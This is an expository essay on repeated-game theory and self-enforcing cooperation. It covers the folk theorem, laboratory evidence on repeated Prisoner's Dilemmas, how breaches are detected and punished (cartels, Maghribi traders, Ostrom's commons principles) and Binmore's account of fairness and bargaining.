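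Carrying out the harshest possible threat may hurt the punisher. James Friedman showed in 1971 that this problem disappears if the players threaten only to return to an equilibrium of the single game, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result to harsher threats by rewarding players who carry out a punishment.

Self-interested parties do cooperate in practice without goodwill or an outside enforcer. Binmore describes the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones to examine without a written contract. They don't cheat, because anyone suspected of misconduct is shut out of the market. Vampire bats do something similar with no notion of a contract. A bat that goes without blood for several nights dies, and a hungry one begs from its roostmates. They sometimes regurgitate a meal even for an unrelated bat, and are much more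 likely to do so for one that has fed them before.

The same proof supports many other outcomes, some of them bad. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium, since no player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Exploitation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose Adam plays hawk in every third round while Eve always plays dove, and he threatens to play hawk forever if she refuses. He averages about 2.3 and she averages about 1.3. She would get 2 from equal cooperation but only 1 by resisting, so she accepts the arrangement if she is patient enough. A corrupt society can be equally stable. Binmore points out that harsh penalties for the few offenders who are caught do little when nearly everyone is guilty, because each person is unlikely to be caught.

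Stability is therefore necessary for a good arrangement but does not guarantee one. It is also a weak basis for prediction. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that even a stricter version of equilibrium that excludes empty threats rules out almost no pattern of behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Ten years of cooperation and ten years of fighting are both consistent with the theory. The theory is most useful when it rules something out, as it does when a party's discount factor is below its threshold.

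### A known last round

The folk theorem requires that the players never know they have reached the final round. If they know that round 100 is the last, both play hawk in it, because a breach then has no consequences. They can foresee this in round 99, so cooperating then cannot secure cooperation in round 100, and both play hawk in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never begins. FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment* sets out this argument for two rounds and extends it to any fixed number.

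People do not behave like this in long games. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs 100 times. Both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. Flood concluded that equilibrium was a poor guide to behaviour. John Nash, who had introduced the equilibrium concept now named after him, replied that the pair had really played one long game instead of 100 separate ones. He wrote that grim strategies were "very nearly at equilibrium" in that long game, and would be an exact equilibrium if its end were uncertain. He also doubted that anyone could reason back through 100 rounds, and expected a flurry of aggression near the end.

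Human lives and societies are finite, so the difficulty matters for Binmore's theory, which relies on the folk theorem to show which social contracts are available. The philosopher Brian Skyrms examines three ways to recover cooperation in finite games, each anticipated in Nash's reply or in later work on players' beliefs about each other.

One way to explain cooperation in a game with a known last round is to limit the players' powers of reasoning. Abraham Neyman modelled them in 1985 as simple machines with only a few internal states. Such a machine can copy the other player's last move, but it cannot count to 100, so it cannot cooperate until the final round and then defect. This approach leaves Binmore's theory almost intact, because players still choose the best strategy they can manage and a social contract is still an equilibrium. It suits habits and informal norms better than dealings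 between firms or governments, which employ people to keep track of dates. Cooperation may also still collapse in the last few rounds if players can reconsider their strategies as the end approaches.

Roy Radner accepts strategies that are close to the best reply. In 100 rounds of Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate throughout get 200 points each. One who defects only in the last round gets 201, a gain of a hundredth of a point per round, which many people might not bother to collect. But in the last round itself, the choice is between 2 points and 3. If the players must stay close to the best reply for whatever remains of the game, they cooperate while many rounds are left and stop towards the end. This fits awkwardly with Binmore's claim that only equilibria last, and with the near-equilibria that broke down in his Michigan experiment. People also differ in how large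 a gain they will ignore, and an arrangement that needs them to ignore large gains is fragile.

Players may also be unsure what kind of person they face. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that the other player is a committed reciprocator can keep self-interested players cooperating until near the end, because each wants to preserve the other's doubt. Binmore's model of employers and workers, with its one reciprocator in eight, works this way. But a planner choosing a social contract of this kind would be choosing what citizens believe about each other, which looks more like running a propaganda campaign than designing an institution. This objection is much weaker if the beliefs are true, as they would be if people really did meet a reciprocator one time in eight.

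The limit on reasoning does the least damage to Binmore's theory, and the three ideas can be combined. All three leave cooperation least secure in the final rounds. That may not matter if every round is worth about the same, but it matters a great deal if the largest prize comes last. An agreement with a fixed end date has a known last round from the start, whereas an open-ended one has a known last round only once a party gives notice.

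### Parties who may leave

A party that expects to leave soon behaves much like one in its last round. The other party's departure matters too, because Adam loses the benefit of cooperating if Eve leaves. Suppose each of two firms has a 10 percent chance of closing in any year, independently of the other, and each values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's. The discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.77, which is high enough to sustain cooperation when the prize is 3 but not when it is 6. With ten such firms, and an arrangement that ends if any of them closes, the discount factor falls to about 0.33, too low even for Binmore's original game. An arrangement that continues after a member leaves, or that binds the member's successor, avoids most of this loss.

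Discount factors can also change while an arrangement is running. A firm near bankruptcy or a minister near an election may stop caring about later rounds even if the payoffs stay the same. If the other parties see this coming, they have less reason to keep cooperating and may breach first. The designer should therefore test whether each party would still keep its side in a bad year.

### Many players

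The grim strategy is especially fragile in large groups. Suppose each member defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, and one defection ends cooperation for everyone. Someone will defect by mistake in about 4 percent of rounds in a group of four, but in about 63 percent in a group of a hundred, where cooperation is unlikely to survive the second round. The folk theorem covers games with many players, but when there are more than two, they need a way to penalise the offender without abandoning cooperation altogether.

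Gintis raises a deeper objection, that the equilibria described by the folk theorem lack dynamic stability in games with several players, and that Binmore was wrong to build his theory on them. An equilibrium is dynamically stable if a population tends to return to it after a disturbance. Without this stability, small changes can accumulate until cooperation fails.

In a population of grim players, nobody defects, so a newcomer who always plays dove does exactly as well as everyone else, and nothing stops such newcomers from becoming more common. But they never punish defection, so once there are enough of them, a player who always defects can prosper. If players meet in pairs in Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, such a defector does better than the cooperators once more than about 44 percent of the population always play dove.

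Binmore answers that the standard is too strict. No pure strategy (one without randomising) can meet it in any indefinitely repeated game, because some other strategy always does equally well. For the same reason, none can satisfy the biologists' formal definition of evolutionary stability. If an equally good alternative disqualified an equilibrium, evolution could never settle on one in a repeated game. He and Larry Samuelson argue that a population instead drifts for long periods through sets of equilibria with the same payoffs. People keep cooperating while their strategies gradually change.

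This is a good reply to the claim that such cooperation cannot last, but it does not show that the drift is harmless. It also helps Binmore that unconditional doves do as well as grim players only while nobody cheats. Against a permanent defector, a dove gets 0 in every round, while a grim player gets 0 once and 1 thereafter. A few cheats therefore give retaliators an advantage and slow the drift towards unconditional trust. Having no cheats at all is more dangerous, because an arrangement that nobody has broken for years may have lost the members who would respond to a breach.

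The number of players does not by itself determine whether they will cooperate. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models of large populations and emphasises how people interact, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A hundred traders who deal in pairs and know each other's records are much better placed to sustain cooperation than a hundred people who contribute anonymously to one pot. Gintis's objection applies most strongly to the anonymous contributors.

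### How people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

Experimenters reproduce the discount factor by using a die or a computer after each round to determine at random whether the same pair will play again. The subjects know the odds. Early results were discouraging. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round rose from 0.105 to 0.895. In their 1983 experiment, cooperation was higher when that chance was 0.5 than when it was 0.895. But the subjects in both experiments played against a programmed strategy instead of each other, were not paid in proportion to their scores, and had almost no chance to learn.

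Dal Bó corrected these faults in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played each other for money, with a new partner in each repeated game. Once they had some experience, they cooperated 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 percent when the chance was one half, and 38 percent when it was three quarters.

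He also tested whether people were responding to the chance of future rounds or merely to the length of the game. Some subjects played exactly four rounds, the average length of a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round. In the first round, 35 percent of them cooperated, compared with 46 percent in the random-ending games. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 11 percent in the fixed games, about the same as in a game played once, but was still 35 percent in the random-ending games. Cooperation collapsed when the ending was known, as the theory predicts, but among these subjects much of the drop came in the later rounds.

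The sharpest test used two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a one-half chance of continuing. In the first, T was 100, R was 65 and P was 35, so the threshold for sustaining mutual cooperation was 0.54, just above the one-half chance. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, so the threshold was 0.45, just below that chance. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. The threshold evidently mattered, although most rounds in the second version still lacked mutual cooperation.

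Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, and estimated how experience would have changed Roth and Murnighan's results. The table shows the percentage of subjects cooperating in the first round with a new partner.

| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Estimate for the first repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
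| Estimate for the seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Estimate for the fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners play almost the same way whether a game will probably end at once or probably go on. With practice, they learn to defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. At least one of the two economists was an author of the studies that supplied 73 percent of the subjects, but they report that their main results also hold in other researchers' data.

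Many people still defect when a game passes the threshold. When mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, 53 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round by the fifteenth repeated game, compared with 17 percent when it could not. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robots, also reports that a significant proportion of subjects always defect even when the chance of continuing is high enough for the grim strategy to be an equilibrium. John Duffy and Jack Ochs ran an experiment with a 0.9 chance of another round and payoffs that match Binmore's except for scale. Dal Bó reports that cooperation in their experiment reached 55 percent when pairs stayed together and 6 percent when subjects changed partners after every round. The prospect of meeting again greatly increased cooperation, but 45 percent of choices in fixed pairs were still defections, even though the game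 was far above its threshold.

Uncertainty about the other player explains much of the gap. The threshold assumes that Eve will cooperate if Adam does, but she may intend to defect from the start. Suppose each player chooses between the grim strategy and permanent defection in Binmore's game, with a discount factor of 0.9. Two grim players get 20 each in total, and two defectors get 10 each. If they choose differently, the grim player gets 9 and the defector gets 12. These payoffs make the repeated game a Stag Hunt. Adam should cooperate only if he thinks Eve is likely enough to cooperate too, and the probability required depends on the discount factor.

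| Discount factor | Chance of Eve cooperating that Adam needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 |

At the threshold, Adam has to be certain that Eve will cooperate. If he thinks the odds are even, cooperation is the better choice only when the discount factor reaches two thirds. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation in the fifteenth game averaged 63 percent in experiments that met this stricter condition and 20 percent in those that did not. Among the experiments that met it, cooperation was higher when players needed less confidence in each other. The loss from cooperating alone therefore matters in practice, although it is not in the original formula.

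The evidence is thinner for larger groups. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues in which contributions to a public good were no higher when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed end, though they fell less from the first round to the last. Subjects in the two-player experiments knew the exact chance of another round and saw every move their partner made. A designer who has to guess at that chance and at the parties' moves should want a discount factor comfortably above the threshold, and should try to reduce what a party loses if it cooperates and the others do not.

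## Detecting breaches and setting penalties

The calculations so far assumed that the other parties notice every breach immediately. In practice, a firm whose sales have fallen may not know whether a rival has undercut it or customers have lost interest. A designer has to deter breaches that may go unnoticed and keep the arrangement from collapsing when someone wrongly suspects a breach.

### When some breaches go unseen

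Suppose Eve has a probability q of detecting a breach in the round when Adam commits it, and never suspects him when he has complied. If she detects a breach, both play hawk for ever. If she doesn't, they carry on cooperating. (Luck must also affect her payoffs, or she could work out from them what he had done.)

As before, T is Adam's payoff from a breach, R his payoff when both cooperate, P his payoff when both defect, and δ his discount factor. Keeping his side is worth R/(1 − δ). One breach is worth

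T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)R/(1 − δ)].

The bracket averages the two possible futures. Compared with keeping his side, he gains T − R now. With probability q he loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. So he keeps his side when T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ), or

(T − R)(1 − δ) ≤ δq(R − P).

The condition is the same if Adam plans to cheat in every round until Eve catches him. Setting q to 1 gives the earlier threshold for full detection. In Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, T − R and R − P are both 1, so the condition becomes 1 − δ ≤ δq, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The table adds a version in which the prize for a breach is 6.

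| Chance of detecting a breach | Lowest discount factor, prize of 3 | Lowest discount factor, prize of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A designer who knows the parties' discount factors can use the formula to calculate how much monitoring they need. The firm with a discount factor of 0.855 would need a 17 percent chance of detection to keep to the convention if the prize were 3, and a 68 percent chance if the prize were 6.

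Slow detection does similar damage. If a breach is always discovered, but only after four rounds, Adam will cheat in all four if he cheats at all. In Binmore's game he then keeps his side of the agreement only if δ⁴ is at least 1/2, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.84.

### When nobody cheated

Monitoring can also raise a false alarm. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to hold back output to keep the price high. The firms can see the market price but not each other's output, and a low price may mean either that one of them has overproduced or that demand is weak.

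The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all return to their ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The cartel is stable if, at the agreed output, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

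No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and all of them know it. When the price drops, they can infer that weak demand caused it, yet they still fight the price war because each firm's best reply is to expand output when the others do. If the firms forgave low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, they could overproduce without risk and the agreement would collapse.

In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. The firms therefore fight about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, which the two economists treat as presumptive evidence that the cartel worked this way. In this model, price wars help sustain the cartel, though observers had usually taken them as a sign that a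 cartel was failing.

False alarms are a strong reason to limit how long a penalty lasts. Suppose in Binmore's game, with a discount factor of 0.9, an alarm follows half of all breaches but also 5 percent of rounds in which everybody complied. If the penalty is permanent, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average and then ends for good, and each player's discounted average payoff is 1.69 per round. The shortest penalty that still deters cheating is four rounds, which raises the average payoff to 1.87, compared with 2 if there were no alarms. If the rate of false alarms rose to 20 percent, even a permanent penalty would fail to deter cheating, because a player who complied would probably be penalized soon anyway.

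The designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but then more breaches go unpunished. It is better to identify the offender where possible. The firms in Green and Porter's model have to penalise everyone because they cannot single out a suspect. Green and Porter contrast this with a cartel that divides its market by region, where both the poaching and the poacher's identity are obvious.

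### How harsh a penalty should be

Penalties can be milder when breaches are more likely to be detected. In Binmore's game, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no false alarms, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a breach if detection is certain. The penalty must last three rounds if the chance of detection is one half, and six if it is one quarter.

Trades where trust is vital sometimes exclude a cheat for good, as the Antwerp diamond market does. Binmore quotes a dealer in New York's antiques trade, which works similarly: "The ones who betray you, bye-bye." Among social insiders, penalties are usually as light as possible, because the next offender could be one of them, or a friend or relative. Binmore's extreme example is Napoleon's comfortable first exile on Elba, since any ruler may be overthrown. By contrast, he says, comfortable voters do not expect ever to steal a pizza,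 so California could adopt a law that imposed very long sentences for a third offence. These examples are anecdotes. False alarms give insiders another reason to favour leniency, because they could be accused by mistake.

Insiders also tend to increase penalties in stages. In hunter-gatherer societies, the group first laughs at an offender, then refuses to talk to him, and expels him only if he persists. Binmore sees the same sequence in universities, where colleagues mock an awkward theory, then stop mentioning it, and finally keep its author out of print. Most penalties are milder still, such as a shoulder turned slightly away or a gruffer greeting, and often neither person notices the punishment. Such small penalties work because foragers watch each other constantly. Binmore thinks most of his readers would find that envious scrutiny stifling, so a designer who borrows the mild penalties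 has to find another way to detect breaches as reliably.

Withdrawing cooperation punishes an offender without anyone having to overpower him, but it can take away only what future cooperation is worth to him. Active harm, such as a fine or the seizure of property, can take more. If the prize for a breach is 10, the gain is 8, and the chance of detection is one-half, a fine must be at least 16 to deter the breach by itself. Collecting that fine is difficult because, at a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the arrangement is worth only 9 to the offender, so he would rather leave than pay 16. The parties could solve this by depositing the money in advance. Active harm also invites retaliation, which wiped out the gains from punishment in some laboratory experiments.

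### Penalties that the parties negotiate away

Suppose Adam has breached and the agreed penalty is several rounds of mutual defection. He can point out to Eve that the penalty will hurt them both and suggest that they go back to cooperating instead. In each of those rounds she would get 2 by agreeing and 1 by insisting on the penalty, so she has good reason to agree. But if Adam could foresee that she would agree, the penalty did not deter him from breaching.

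*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) proposed a test for this weakness. An equilibrium specifies what the players do after every possible history. Farrell and Maskin call it weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both players would do better by following what it specifies for a different history. The grim strategy fails the test because, after a breach, both players would do better by acting as if it had not happened.

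In the Prisoner's Dilemma the remedy is to make the offender pay the victim. After a breach, Adam plays dove for one round while Eve plays hawk, and then both return to dove. If he refuses to take the loss, the penalty starts again. With Binmore's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the total values to Adam are:

- 20 if he never breaches;
- 19.2 if he breaches once and then accepts the penalty;
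- 18 from the start of the penalty if he accepts it, and 17.2 if he first refuses and accepts it a round later.

So he does best to comply, and to accept the penalty if he has breached. Eve gets 3 in the penalty round instead of 2, so she has no reason to waive the penalty. The same idea can work in a group whose members deal in pairs. The offender does favours for her next partner and receives nothing in return, while everyone else continues to cooperate.

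The remedy is harder to apply in other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two identical firms that collude to earn the largest possible joint profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each must receive more than a ninth of that profit for the agreement to survive renegotiation. If they compete on price, each must receive almost a third, because an offender can easily undercut the firm meant to profit from the penalty. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, renegotiation rules out any improvement on the equilibrium of the game played once. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of the original proofs and repaired the proof under slightly more demanding conditions. The Prisoner's Dilemma example above does not depend on that proof, since its figures can be checked directly.

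Green and Porter's price wars look especially vulnerable to renegotiation, because all the firms lose money in them and all know that nobody cheated. The model shows why the firms ought to carry out the penalty, but it doesn't let them meet and agree to skip it once.

Conventions can also govern how people respond to such proposals. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, add a stage to each round in which a player may propose a new plan for the rest of the game. If Adam proposes to cancel a penalty, Eve may refuse because refusing leads to a future that favours her. Adam can anticipate this and not propose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, renegotiation then rules out none of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. But the same mechanism can protect a bad arrangement. Their example is a dictatorship in which every citizen would prefer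 a rebellion, but anyone who proposes one can expect the others to reject it and be rewarded for punishing the proposer.

A public record can help too. Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, imagine a society that labels a partnership either "fine" or "dysfunctional". It becomes dysfunctional when one partner lets the other down, and fine again after both have withheld effort in the same round. The partners cooperate only when the label is "fine". Because they cannot change the label by talking, and base their plans only on it, they have no better plan to switch to while it is "dysfunctional". This suggests that an inspectorate could be useful by publishing its findings, even if it has no power to punish. The argument is weakest in assuming that the partners will follow the label even when both would gain by ignoring it.

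### Who does the punishing

A penalty that deters cheating benefits the whole group, but its burden may fall on whoever carries it out. Punishing is therefore a public good, and each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Some subjects in laboratory experiments paid to punish anyway, but a designer cannot count on members doing so.

One way to make members carry out penalties is to punish those who don't. The usual proof of the folk theorem relies on this. With two players, the victim punishes the offender only because he would otherwise punish her for letting him off, an oddity that Eric van Damme addressed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). This is logically consistent, but it is hard to imagine a cheat enforcing his own punishment. In a larger group, other members could enforce it, but they would have to monitor the punishers as well as the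 cheats.

Rewarding enforcers is usually simpler, as the Italian alpine villages did by giving their guards a share of the fines. Binmore reports that in some foraging societies, a person may take some food from someone she thinks has more than his share, and he cannot resist if the rest of the group agrees with her. Anthropologists call this tolerated stealing. The enforcer benefits immediately, but this also gives her a reason to see a breach where there was none, which is why the group's agreement matters.

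### Merchants and diamond dealers

Punishment may also require no sacrifice, because each member would refuse to deal with a cheat out of self-interest. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They employed agents to sell their goods in distant ports, who could easily steal some of the proceeds and blame a bad market.

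Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved the problem by forming a coalition. Members hired each other as agents, shared news about who had cheated, and expected each other not to hire anyone who had cheated a member. The boycott is in each merchant's own interest, even if he doesn't care about the earlier victim, because a known cheat needs higher pay to stay honest. An agent in good standing risks losing future work with other members if he cheats, whereas a known cheat has no such work to lose.

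The traders also dealt with each other as equals. According to *Trading on Reputation*, an article in *Reason*, either of two correspondents could be the employer in one transaction and the agent in the next. A man who cheated as an agent therefore risked the goods he had entrusted to others. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, built two more models to include features of the traders' practice that had no role in Greif's analysis. He argues that the penalties they used may have been necessary because information was so poor. The trade ended because a ruler banned non-Muslims from trading between Egypt and the Far East, not because of cheating, and the group merged into the wider Jewish community.

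Historians dispute whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that it did. They argue that the traders used the courts to enforce agency agreements, though they accept that some traders had a web of trusted associates who helped with enforcement. Greif had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He concluded from a quantitative analysis of the surviving documents that the law played only a marginal part in long-distance trade, and he accused his critics of citing legal actions unrelated to that trade. In a later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he maintained that the threat of losing future business with the group was particularly important.

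Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce some agreements, but they disagree about how far it extended beyond close associates and how much the courts contributed. Greif's model remains a good explanation of why self-interested people would join a boycott, but it is unclear whether the Maghribi traders did business without legal enforcement.

Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how New York's diamond trade handles disputes. Members of the city's Diamond Dealers Club must take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators. If a dealer does not pay what the arbitrators award, the club posts the fact in its trading hall and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Because the club publicises the arbitrators' finding rather than one dealer's accusation, a rumour is less likely to ruin an honest trader. But the ordinary courts will enforce the club's awards,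 so the system does not rely on self-enforcement alone.

### Shared pastures and irrigation canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom assembled the largest body of evidence on communities that enforce their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined shared resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation systems, which users can ruin if everyone takes as much as they like. Some of the arrangements she described had lasted for centuries.

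In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed a villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the money. Farmers around Valencia in Spain took irrigation water in turn. The next farmer was already waiting at the canal and would lose water if the one before him ran over time, so monitoring his neighbour took almost no extra effort.

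Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted:

1. The boundaries of the resource, and of the group entitled to use it, are clear.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition.
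6. Members have cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.
7. The government lets the users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules and monitors.

Ostrom explains that a small fine, as the fifth principle recommends, shows the offender and everyone who hears of it that breaches get noticed. Someone who took water in an emergency can pay it and remain a willing member, whereas a ruinous fine could turn him against the arrangement. Those who keep breaking the rules face heavier penalties, so the principle is less lenient towards self-interested people than it may look.

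In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies and found good support for the principles overall. They recommended splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied enforcement more directly in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), which covered 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the groups regularly monitored and enforced their rules, whether or not the groups were formally organised or had strong social ties.

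This evidence is mostly correlational. Monitoring may keep forests in good condition, but people may also patrol a forest because it is still worth protecting. Ostrom derived the principles largely from arrangements that had survived, although she also compared them with cases that had failed. Reviewers who test the principles have to judge whether each one was present from other people's field reports, which are often incomplete. Survival is also a limited measure of success, since a village can preserve its pasture for centuries by excluding poorer neighbours.

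Ostrom's seventh principle requires the government's tolerance, and some of her successful groups relied on officials or courts for support, so the cases do not show that communities can always do without the state. Monitoring was also unusually easy in these cases, because neighbours could readily see a cow on a mountainside or an open sluice gate and had an immediate reason to complain.

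## Choosing how the gains are divided

Parties to a stable arrangement can still disagree about how to divide the gains. By the folk theorem, a repeated game usually has many equilibria. Many of these are efficient, meaning that nobody can get more without somebody else getting less, but they divide the gains differently. Moving from one efficient division to another always leaves someone worse off, so the parties cannot choose between them by appealing to their common benefit. Until they agree on a division, none of them knows what it has to do to comply.

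A group with a leader can let the leader choose how to divide the gains. Binmore thinks fairness evolved so that groups without a leader, such as foraging bands, could also choose. In his view, fairness helps people settle on one of the many balances of power that self-interest could sustain, but it does not replace power. He thinks people use fairness this way so easily that they rarely notice. For example, they seldom argue about who goes through a door first, how long one person may talk before it is another's turn, or who takes how much of a popular dish.

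### From sharing food to the original position

Binmore traces fairness to food-sharing. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and on some days only one of them finds food. Both are safer in the long run if the lucky one shares, as vampire bats do. When they agree on how much to share, neither knows who will be lucky on any given day. If their chances are equal, each has to care as much about the unlucky person's share as the lucky person's. This is a form of insurance, and they can enforce it without a court because they deal with each other repeatedly.

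The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice*. He asked what kind of society people would agree to if a "veil of ignorance" kept them from knowing their place in it. He called this imagined bargain the original position. Binmore believes that the original position appeals to people because they already use something like it every day. It resembles the rule of doing as you would be done by, but it allows for differences in people's tastes.

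One large difference between the two situations is that a forager really may come home hungry tomorrow, whereas Adam will never wake up as Eve. Binmore guesses that people got from the first to the second through family life. Relatives already give some weight to each other's welfare (one eighth for a full cousin, by Hamilton's rule), so they have a way to compare a relative's gains with their own. People then began to treat outsiders who joined the group as honorary relatives. Applying a family habit to strangers would usually fail, but in some cases it also led to an equilibrium of the wider game and could last.

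Bargaining in the original position requires what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in a different one. In his example, someone might rather be Eve with a fig leaf than Adam with an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and Adam likes apples. Anyone making this comparison must judge Eve's situation by Eve's tastes, but need not care about her. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, such preferences amount to an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's.

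Binmore expresses this rate as the ratio of two positive numbers, which he calls social indices. If Adam's index is 1 and Eve's is 2, two units of gain to Eve count for as much as one unit to Adam. Binmore thinks people pick up these indices by unconsciously imitating those they admire or respect, so the indices vary between cultures and between situations within a culture. He can therefore claim that all working fairness norms have the same structure even though people in different places disagree about what is fair.

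### How enforcement changes the result

Suppose Adam and Eve can cooperate in many ways, and the best gains available to them lie on a quarter circle of radius 10. If x is Adam's gain over the status quo and y is Eve's, then x² + y² = 100. Adam could gain 10 and Eve nothing, or the reverse, or they could settle on any point on the curve in between. Adam's social index is 1 and Eve's is 2.

Behind the veil, a person has an even chance of turning out to be Adam or Eve. To compare the two roles, that person divides each gain by its index, which puts both gains into common units. The best average comes from making

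x/1 + y/2

as large as possible. This is the utilitarian rule. Giving Eve one more unit adds 1/2 to the sum, but on the circle it takes about y/x units from Adam. The sum is therefore largest where y/x = 1/2, or x = 2y. Substituting this into the equation for the circle gives 5y² = 100, so Eve gains about 4.5 and Adam about 8.9.

The deal lasts if an outside agency enforces it. Harsanyi relied on "moral commitment" for enforcement and Rawls on "natural duty", but Binmore objects that both men invented their enforcer. Without one, whoever turns out to be Eve would like to go back behind the veil and draw again, because her gain of 4.5 is worth only 2.2 common units, while Adam's is worth 8.9. Binmore's "game of morals" allows this. As Rasmusen explains, any player can call for a return behind the veil at any time, knowing that somebody else may then do the same. An outcome is fair if nobody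 would call for a return.

Nobody has a reason to appeal if both roles are worth the same in common units:

x/1 = y/2.

Now y = 2x, so 5x² = 100, and Adam gains about 4.5 while Eve gains about 8.9. Each role is worth 4.5 common units. Binmore calls this the egalitarian rule. His general formula measures gains from the status quo. If s is what a person has without the agreement, x what that person has with it, and w the social index, then

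(x − s)/w

must be the same for Adam and Eve. Their gains are therefore in proportion to their indices, and are equal only if the indices are.

The table compares these results with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains.

| Rule | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total in common units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 8.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| Egalitarian | 4.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
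| Nash bargaining solution | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |

Eve's higher index helps her under the egalitarian rule, because she needs twice as many units as Adam to match him. It hurts her under the utilitarian rule, because each unit she receives adds only half a common unit to the total, so a utilitarian enforcer gives more to Adam. In this example, the total is also a fifth lower without an enforcer.

The utilitarian rule ignores what the parties could get on their own. Suppose the curve shows total payoffs, and Eve could get 5 without any agreement. The utilitarian rule gives her 4.5, so she would leave unless somebody stopped her. The egalitarian rule measures her gain from 5 and gives her about 9.7 and Adam 2.4. If nobody can force Eve to stay, only a rule that gives her at least 5 can work.

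### How bargaining power affects what is fair

In 1950 John Nash asked what two rational people would agree on if they bargained face to face. With equal bargaining power, they would choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. On the quarter circle, both gain about 7.1, for a product of 50, compared with 40 under either of the other rules. The solution needs no social indices. Measuring Adam's gains in units half the size would double every product, so the same division would still have the largest one. The solution does depend on the parties' fallbacks. If Eve could get 5 on her own, it would give her 8.4 and Adam 5.4.

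Binmore argues that social evolution gradually changes the indices until the egalitarian division is the same as the Nash solution, so in the long run people end up with roughly what they could have got by bargaining. In the original example, Eve's index would fall relative to Adam's until the two were equal and both gained 7.1.

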